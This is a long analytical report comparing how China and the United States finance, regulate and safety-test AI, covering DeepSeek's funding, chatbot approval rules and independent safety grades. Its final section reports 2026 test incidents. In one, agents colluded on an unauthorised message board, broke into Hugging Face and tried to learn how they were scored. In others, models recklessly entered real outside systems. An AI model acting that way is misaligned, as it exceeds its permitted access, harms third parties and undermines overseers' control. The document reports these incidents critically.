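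Electric cars are the best-known case. About 500 Chinese ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 with help from subsidies and tax breaks, and around 400 of them had closed after subsidies began to shrink. Price wars forced the survivors to cut costs, and in 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars to Tesla's 1.64 million. Wang sees the same pattern starting in AI. The Hundred Model War cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%. In the first half of 2025, customers of China's public clouds used almost five times as much model output as in all of 2024.

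These successes don't show that the funds were worth their cost. Wei and colleagues think the well-known winners are probably a small percentage of all guidance funds, and some of the winners might have found money elsewhere. Li and Ban (2025) are more favourable. In *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, they reviewed statistical studies by Chinese economists and concluded that the funds, for all their problems, have been a "good enough" solution.

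The Chinese government appears willing to take large financial losses, even though the officials who invest its money are very cautious about their own careers. It mainly wants industries that can compete with America's, so it can accept returns that would ruin a private fund. But failed investments in AI may leave less of value behind than failed investments in cars did. A failed carmaker's suppliers and trained workers can serve a competitor for years. Engineers can also move on from an abandoned, low-ranked language model, but the model itself is worth almost nothing and the chips are ageing.

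### DeepSeek's long wait

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose cheap and capable model unsettled the industry in early 2025, avoided this system for its first three years. According to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it entirely from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors to demand a listing or a product.

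Liang explained his plans to investors in May 2026, at a private meeting that lasted three hours and 44 minutes. A transcript spread online in July. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily obtained a copy, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that it was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it (Feng, 2026).

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek was working on AGI and that everything it sold was a by-product. It would not make video or 3D generators, because he thought they had little to do with intelligence. He compared the consumer market of 2025 and the business market of 2026 to sesame seeds, and the larger opportunity further ahead to a watermelon. He said a full turn to commerce was "very distant". Discussing product lines with him in the previous three years would have been a waste of time, he said, because nobody could have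 foreseen what the technology would do.

He called restraint DeepSeek's core strategy. The company publishes its models, keeps its prices low and doesn't try to capture every customer. He argued that AI will be so valuable that even a small share of the profits will be enormous, while a company that tries to keep them all will be "abandoned by history". He would rather improve his chance of building AGI than increase his share of what it earns. A company that gives up half of the profits can still expect to earn more if doing so more than doubles its chance of building AGI.

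It is less obvious that restraint improves the odds of achieving AGI. Liang's reasons were mostly about people. He said that staff take pride in open models and low prices, and that competitors have less cause for hostility. In remarks from the meeting collected by the Chinese publication “elsewhere”, he says he will definitely achieve AGI if he can keep his team stable. He also says that the link between restraint and success fits his intuition, and the evidence for it is no stronger than that.

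On Liang's roadmap, the step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons through a problem before answering, and the step for 2026 is agents. Next comes continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work, as an employee does, instead of needing the full background each time. Liang expects a model with that ability to do nearly everything people can do, including developing its own successor. Robots come last. This order is closer to the American theory of recursive self-improvement than to the Chinese theories that start with the physical world. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, Liang gave no date.

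He was much more exact about money, saying that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he described as only a sixfold profit. The two figures are consistent if servers last five years. If they last three, the same prices would recover the cost 3.6 times.

Liang's prices recover the cost of servers very quickly, bringing in 120 yuan a year for every 100 spent, against the roughly 22 needed for an 8% return over six years. His figure covers only the equipment and leaves out research, which earns nothing directly. He also said DeepSeek could raise its prices by half, or even double them, without losing much use, so he is giving up some income. But the low prices also have a commercial purpose. Anyone can run DeepSeek's open models and sell access to them, and Liang believes his costs are low enough that nobody else can do so profitably at his prices.

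DeepSeek is therefore patient about research but quick to recover its spending on servers. Liang hoped for several hundred million dollars in revenue from business customers in 2026 and thought the company might soon make a net profit. If AI stopped improving, he said, selling access to existing models would be enough to support a listed company.

Some of the restraint is involuntary. Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan of its new funding, and that only a shortage of computing power kept it from building bigger models. He wanted money from the people he was speaking to, but the speech is more credible than most because he had run the company this way for years before he had any investors.

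The cost of computing eventually forced Liang to accept outside money, according to Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (2026). The first round closed in June 2026 at about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), valuing DeepSeek at $52 billion to $59 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. The other investors had to put their money in a partnership that he manages, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), and such partners normally have little say in decisions.

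Investors accepted these terms eagerly. Tencent, CATL, JD.com, NetEase and the national AI fund all took part, according to 林 (2026), *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. So did the luggage maker Korrun, through a 40 million yuan investment in a fund that held a stake. DeepSeek started a second round in July. It raised its target twice and had collected around $15 billion by October, according to Gonzalez (2026), *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the total at nearly $16 billion and says that powerful state-backed institutions joined. Registration records described in Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) include two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese investors can evidently be patient with a founder they believe in, as American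 investors were with Amazon.

DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a public listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* put the application in late 2026 or early 2027. By October DeepSeek was speeding up its preparations and might list early in 2027 (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026)). The STAR Market allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, so Liang could keep control. He would still have to publish regular accounts, and shareholders might be less relaxed about passing up small gains.

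### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Like the American hyperscalers, China's largest technology companies fund their AI with money from older businesses. Alibaba has online shopping, Tencent has games and the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance has TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. They can fund research for years without seeking money from local governments or venture funds.

China's big technology companies have spent more carefully than their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and that November its chief executive said this might be too little. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026. The four largest American spenders spent about that much in ten days in the third quarter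 of 2026.

Capital spending as a share of revenue is a fairer measure of appetite because it accounts for the companies' different sizes. In the third quarter of 2025, it was about 7% at Tencent, 13% at Alibaba and 23% at Alphabet. Tencent had cut its capital spending by 24% from a year earlier and blamed a shortage of chips, so limited supply explains some of the gap with Alphabet.

Alibaba took more financial risk than Tencent. Its free cash flow in that quarter was about minus 22 billion yuan because it was spending on AI infrastructure and subsidising fast deliveries in a price war. Alphabet's free cash flow didn't turn negative until a year later. Tencent has also bought a stake in DeepSeek and its long-term research. This costs less than matching Alphabet's data centres and limits Tencent's losses if Liang turns out to be wrong.

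### Start-ups that answer to other people

Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot also want to build AGI, but none of them has a hedge fund or a shopping site to pay for it. Z.ai lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million. Its backers have included a fund owned by Beijing's Haidian district, where the company is based.

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong one day apart in January 2026, raising roughly $560 million and $620 million. Anthropic raised about 70 times as much as the two combined when it listed ten months later. Even DeepSeek's two rounds, at about $22 billion, came to little more than a quarter of Anthropic's total.

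Listing early may give a founder more time, even though it can look like impatience. Investors usually have to give up their redemption rights when a company lists in Hong Kong, so the founder no longer risks a personal debt if they demand their money back. But the company then has to report its losses publicly, and investors can sell after one bad set of results. A falling share price makes it harder to raise money, so managers who expect to need more have a reason to put paying customers ahead of slow research.

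Moonshot stayed private for longer. At the end of 2025 it raised $500 million, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list. Its venture investors, however, will eventually need to sell their shares.

Liang told his investors that China has too many companies building the same kind of model. He expects the market to settle at perhaps two large developers and two small ones. Some start-ups from the Hundred Model War have already accepted lower valuations, changed their business or closed. If Liang is right, more will do the same, and those that signed redemption clauses may have to repay investors with money they had meant to spend on research.

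## Which AI risks does each government refuse to accept?

Chinese officials will accept losing a lot of public money on AI, but they won't let a company release a chatbot to the public until they have checked how it answers political questions. The American government does no such check and leaves most harms to the states and the courts. It acts early mainly when it fears a model could help a foreign rival.

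This difference is hard to see in official documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It used documents collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's AI order, so the overlap may have shrunk since. What each government gives up to enforce its rules is better evidence of which risks it refuses to accept.

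### How does a company launch a chatbot in China?

China has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Regulators have instead written narrower rules, of which the most important for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the measures require a security assessment and registration for any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A company has to do roughly the following:

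1. Clean the training data. Staff check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content.
2. Test the answers. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
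3. Test the refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which it is supposed to answer.
4. Pass the security assessment, under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there try the chatbot themselves before passing the file to Beijing.
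5. Register the algorithm, under rules of 2022 that regulators first wrote for recommendation feeds.
6. Label the output. Since September 2025, AI-generated material has had to carry a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata.

The numbers come from a technical document that regulators issued in 2024. A national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, also has 31 risk categories and numerical thresholds, according to Zhang and colleagues. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it sets the criteria for the compulsory assessment.

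The second set of questions in step 3 includes some about China's history and political system, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. But the regulator allows some bad answers. A model that answers 8% of the questions badly will pass a 1,000-question test about 99 times in 100, while one that answers 12% badly will pass about three times in 100. Companies also run keyword filters, which catch some of the remaining bad answers.

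### What did control cost in 2021?

The crackdown on technology companies gives a rough idea of how much economic loss Beijing will accept to stay in control. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The sale would have raised about $37 billion, which would have been a world record. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. That July they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from Chinese app stores, just after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value.

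That figure overstates the losses caused by political control. Regulators also wanted to curb monopolies, risky lending and the cost of raising children, and share prices fell partly because of the American auditing law. Still, the government could see the losses mounting and continued for well over a year.

The Chinese government eased its campaign against the big technology platforms when the economy weakened. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised to support the stock market and to finish "rectifying" the platforms soon. Urban youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and in July regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, which investors took as the end of the campaign. By December 2023 officials were retreating much faster. A draft rule to limit spending in video games cut the combined market value of Tencent and NetEase by nearly $80 billion, and within about a month the government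 had removed the official responsible and taken the draft off its website.

Beijing didn't ease its control of content in the same way. It published the Interim Measures within a week of fining Ant. The government had found that it had to stop frightening investors, but it still wanted to approve chatbots before the public could use them.

### Does Beijing fear an AI catastrophe?

Chinese officials increasingly say that AI risks require emergency planning. A national emergency plan of February 2025 calls for monitoring AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee and the national cyber-emergency team published in 2024 and updated in 2025, covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction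 and the loss of human control over AI. Separate guidelines from the same committee sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies on preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. This may overstate the authorities' concern, since the framework is not binding and listing a risk as a possible emergency commits nobody to much. They acknowledge that current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A Chinese company currently has a clear legal duty to test whether its chatbot will insult the Party, but no equally clear duty to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues propose that China require developers to test for specific dangerous capabilities and decide in advance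 what to do if they find them.

The framework also warns that criminals could misuse open-weight models, yet the government encourages companies to publish them. Beijing accepts this risk to spread the technology and gain influence abroad.

The Chinese government also tolerates some physical danger. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed and killed three students, seconds after its driver-assistance system had handed control back to the driver. After the crash, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving" and tightened its supervision of software updates. But in December it approved the first two Chinese car models for self-driving under set conditions.

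Officials have been quicker to worry about people's attachment to chatbots. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions and took comments on them until late January 2026. Apps would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, and a person would have to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. Companies would need a security assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 active each month. A California law that took effect in January 2026 has similar aims. It requires suicide protocols and, for children, a reminder every three hours, but it relies on injured users to sue instead of checking for harm beforehand.

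### Who protects Americans?

The United States has no general federal AI law either, and politicians have spent much of the past two years arguing over whether the states may have their own. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI rules for ten years. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Zhang and colleagues point out that a president can't pre-empt most of these laws without Congress, and the privacy group EPIC argues the same in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

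Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later attempt at compromise by a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible.

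States have passed the country's main binding laws on catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires state approval before a model is released.

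AI companies used to resist state laws, but they now prefer some of them to the alternatives. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an AI bill in Illinois in May 2026. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that matching laws in enough large states would create a national standard without Congress.

For most other harms, Americans rely on lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and eight other state attorneys general sued on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has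 built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. California sued in November because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a security test.

The prospect of a lawsuit can lead companies to prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth $20 million to society, so the company ought to pay for it. But if injured people would win in court only 30% of the time, the company's expected saving is $6 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the safeguard.

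The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability also fails when the damage exceeds what a company could pay, so it suits frequent, limited harms better than catastrophes. Advance approval works only if officials know what to test for. The harms in the ChatGPT cases often developed over weeks of conversation, and a list of 2,000 single questions might easily have missed them.

### When does Washington step in first?

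The federal government has begun to intervene before harm occurs, usually on grounds of national security and sometimes in secret. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a process for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if companies chose to take part.

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic said that the directive had arrived that afternoon and didn't specify the security concerns. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable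 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The episode lasted 18 days, far less time than many Chinese approvals take, but Chinese companies know beforehand that they will need approval.

One American case concerns encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China could steal the work.

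The New York Times reported the request in early December, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Anonymous sources then told Reuters that Google had paused as well, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). But Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

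The statement also said that "American labs are not the only research labs" and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interpreted this as resistance to limits on their work. But Sam Altman said on a podcast released the next day that the government was right to decide how such research should proceed. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public record therefore doesn't settle exactly what the agency asked for or which companies stopped.

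The NSA is considering going further. Reuters' sources said its proposals include security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant finding. The agency, whose work includes breaking codes, would therefore learn early about new ways to break them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption software. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the new rules would fail too, because foreign companies would do the research instead.

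Even a government that fears China most loses time to it by pausing. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The Commerce Department's estimate in May was larger, at about eight months for one leading Chinese model. Either way, officials who often talk of winning a race were apparently willing to lose time in one part of it to keep a dangerous discovery out of Chinese hands.

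These may not be isolated cases. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If the report is right, America already has some form of the prior approval that its politicians criticise in other countries, but without published rules.

### Do China's rules slow its companies down?

Approval has delayed launches. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the press in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until 31 August. In 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process had taken months. Nobody has published a full record of waiting times, and companies that gave up wouldn't appear in the official register.

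A delayed launch doesn't have to delay research. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and each one waits four months for approval. It will still launch a model every four months, but each will be four months old at launch. Its researchers can work on the next one during the wait, since the Interim Measures exempt research and any service that isn't open to the public. The company does lose some revenue and user feedback, which matters most to a start-up short of cash.

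Chinese regulators have also softened the rules to help industry. Their April 2023 draft would have required companies to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate. The final version, three months later, required only that they take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it added the exemption for research. The regulator approved the first group of chatbots, including Ernie Bot, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

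Chinese courts have also been lenient. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou found that an AI service had infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The American case was much larger, covering about half a million works, but it shows that breaking the law can still be expensive in a country that does not require advance approval. Angela Zhang has argued that China's AI rules look strict but conceal a lenient attitude towards the industry.

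The rules therefore seem to be a smaller obstacle than the shortage of chips, which limits research as well as launches. The rules could become a larger obstacle if agents and companions each need separate approval, or if officials start to test for catastrophic risks, which takes more skill than checking answers about politics.

Europe has gone further than either country in setting AI rules in advance, but has since moved to relax some of them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses outright and sets duties for others according to their risk. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which requires them to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament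 agreed to weaken and delay parts of the law. Under the plan, most of those duties would start in December 2027. Europe has less of an AI industry to protect than China, but its politicians also fear falling behind.

### What do the two publics think?

Chinese people are far more positive about AI than Americans in every large recent survey. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In late 2025, the public relations firm Edelman found that 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans trusted AI. A University of Pennsylvania poll cited by Axios in May 2026 found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next decade.

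Chinese respondents may hide their doubts, especially about a technology that the government promotes. Researchers can estimate how much people hide with a list experiment. They show one random group a list of harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and found that support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower than when people were asked directly.

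Subtracting 25 points from the Ipsos figure would leave 58%, still well above the American 39%. The correction should probably be smaller, because opinions about shopping apps are less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party. The samples are also a problem, because online surveys in China reach mostly educated people in cities.

Censorship can affect even honest survey answers by shaping the news respondents read. Americans read about lawsuits over suicides and about AI companies' own warnings, while Chinese editors have to be careful with stories that make a national priority look bad. We can't tell from a survey how optimistic Chinese respondents would be if they read the same news as Americans. They also have good reasons for optimism that are unrelated to censorship, since new technology has arrived during their lifetimes together with much higher incomes.

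Public opinion doesn't translate directly into policy in either country. AI was rarely a leading issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to Smith, although technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the Democrats won. Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that takes too many risks with AI, but officials watch for public anger, as their response to the Xiaomi crash suggests. Because the Chinese public is mostly pleased with AI, officials face little public pressure to slow it down.

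## Do American or Chinese developers take greater safety risks?

American companies build the most capable, and so potentially the most dangerous, AI models. The best of them also test more carefully than their Chinese competitors and publish more of what they find. Chinese developers build somewhat weaker models and usually take fewer precautions. Neither government clearly requires companies to show that a model couldn't help cause a catastrophe before they release it, so developers choose most of these precautions themselves.

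How dangerous a company's models are, how carefully it tests them and how much it discloses are separate questions. Suppose a leading company's model has a 10% chance of being powerful enough to cause some disaster, and the company's precautions would prevent nine in ten such disasters, leaving a 1% risk. A follower's weaker model has only a 1% chance of being powerful enough, but the follower's precautions would prevent only half of such disasters. Its risk is 0.5%, lower than the leader's even though it is less careful. If the follower later builds a model as powerful as the leader's current one without improving its precautions, its risk rises to 5%.

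Chinese developers aren't far behind American ones. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models from about six months earlier. The gap may be smaller in hacking. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). By August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported similar abilities in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had found flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software.

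### What do companies promise?

Many developers have a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond if a model has them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon until it has added safeguards that block such requests. It then has to test each new model for that ability, decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and act on the result.

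Siddiqui and colleagues compared what developers in the two countries said about such tests in early 2024. Sixteen of their 44 documents came from companies. The researchers read everything line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and type of rule. Two of them independently rated how closely the two countries agreed on each topic, then settled differences in their ratings by discussion.

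American laboratories stated clearly that they needed to test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories showed in white papers that they knew of the practice. The closest Chinese equivalent to these tests was a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. This kind of benchmark can test whether a chatbot will discuss a poison, but it can't measure whether the chatbot's help would make a poisoner more likely to succeed.

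The sample probably makes American developers look more cautious than they are. It has 13 Chinese company documents but only three American ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it leaves out Meta and xAI. Developers may also not do what their documents say when they are under pressure.

American frameworks have since become fuller, but their commitments to pause have weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A framework reduces risk only if someone can enforce it when a launch is worth billions of dollars, but OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives wanted.

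### Chinese testing since 2024

Chinese institutions now do more of the testing that Siddiqui and colleagues found missing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a frontier framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework has "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The current version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory also published its own evaluations, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for which Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

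The Shanghai laboratory trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine other developers' models, but it may also have to judge its own competitors. Asia Society found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' unreleased models, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them.

Commercial laboratories have moved more slowly. According to Asia Society, they generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Several people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 blamed the chip shortage, saying that laboratories short of compute are more likely to test inadequately. This argument suits companies that want American chips, but it has some basis, since testing uses computing power that a company could otherwise sell. A chip shortage doesn't explain why a company would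 not disclose the tests it does run.

Voluntary promises have poorly predicted what developers do. China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made safety commitments through an industry alliance. DeepSeek had not joined the second round as of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Some Chinese developers, including Z.ai, also signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to write safety frameworks. None of the Chinese signatories had kept that pledge as of 2025, although compliance among signatories from other countries was also patchy.

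State-linked testers have found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests found high risks, but that most of the published results don't name the model, so customers can't tell which models to avoid. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely to arise soon, a judgment that could change quickly.

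Chinese developers made other changes in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks. In November, DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and agreed the fee with DeepSeek in advance, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. If "0813" is a date, the report appeared 15 weeks after that version of the model. Concordia AI has also worked with Z.ai and the Shanghai laboratory, which means that much of China's published safety testing depends on one small organisation.

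Most Chinese models still come with no published safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. The study also counts small variants and flagship models equally, and there is no matching American figure.

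### How do independent graders compare them?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
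| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies have an average grade of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice as large as the gap between those averages, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its grade.

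Z.ai and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI in the current harms category, which relies heavily on safety benchmark results. They do much worse on risk assessment, where graders need to see a company's own tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its questionnaire.

Direct tests avoid some of this problem. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites an American government evaluation that found DeepSeek's safeguards much weaker than those of comparable American models. The evaluators work for a rival government, but other researchers also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to bypass.

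### What went wrong in American tests in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

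Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal anything in these cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

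The developers had relied on sealed test environments and on the models' restraint, and at Anthropic both failed at the same time. Network setup errors are ordinary mistakes, so safety should not depend on avoiding them.

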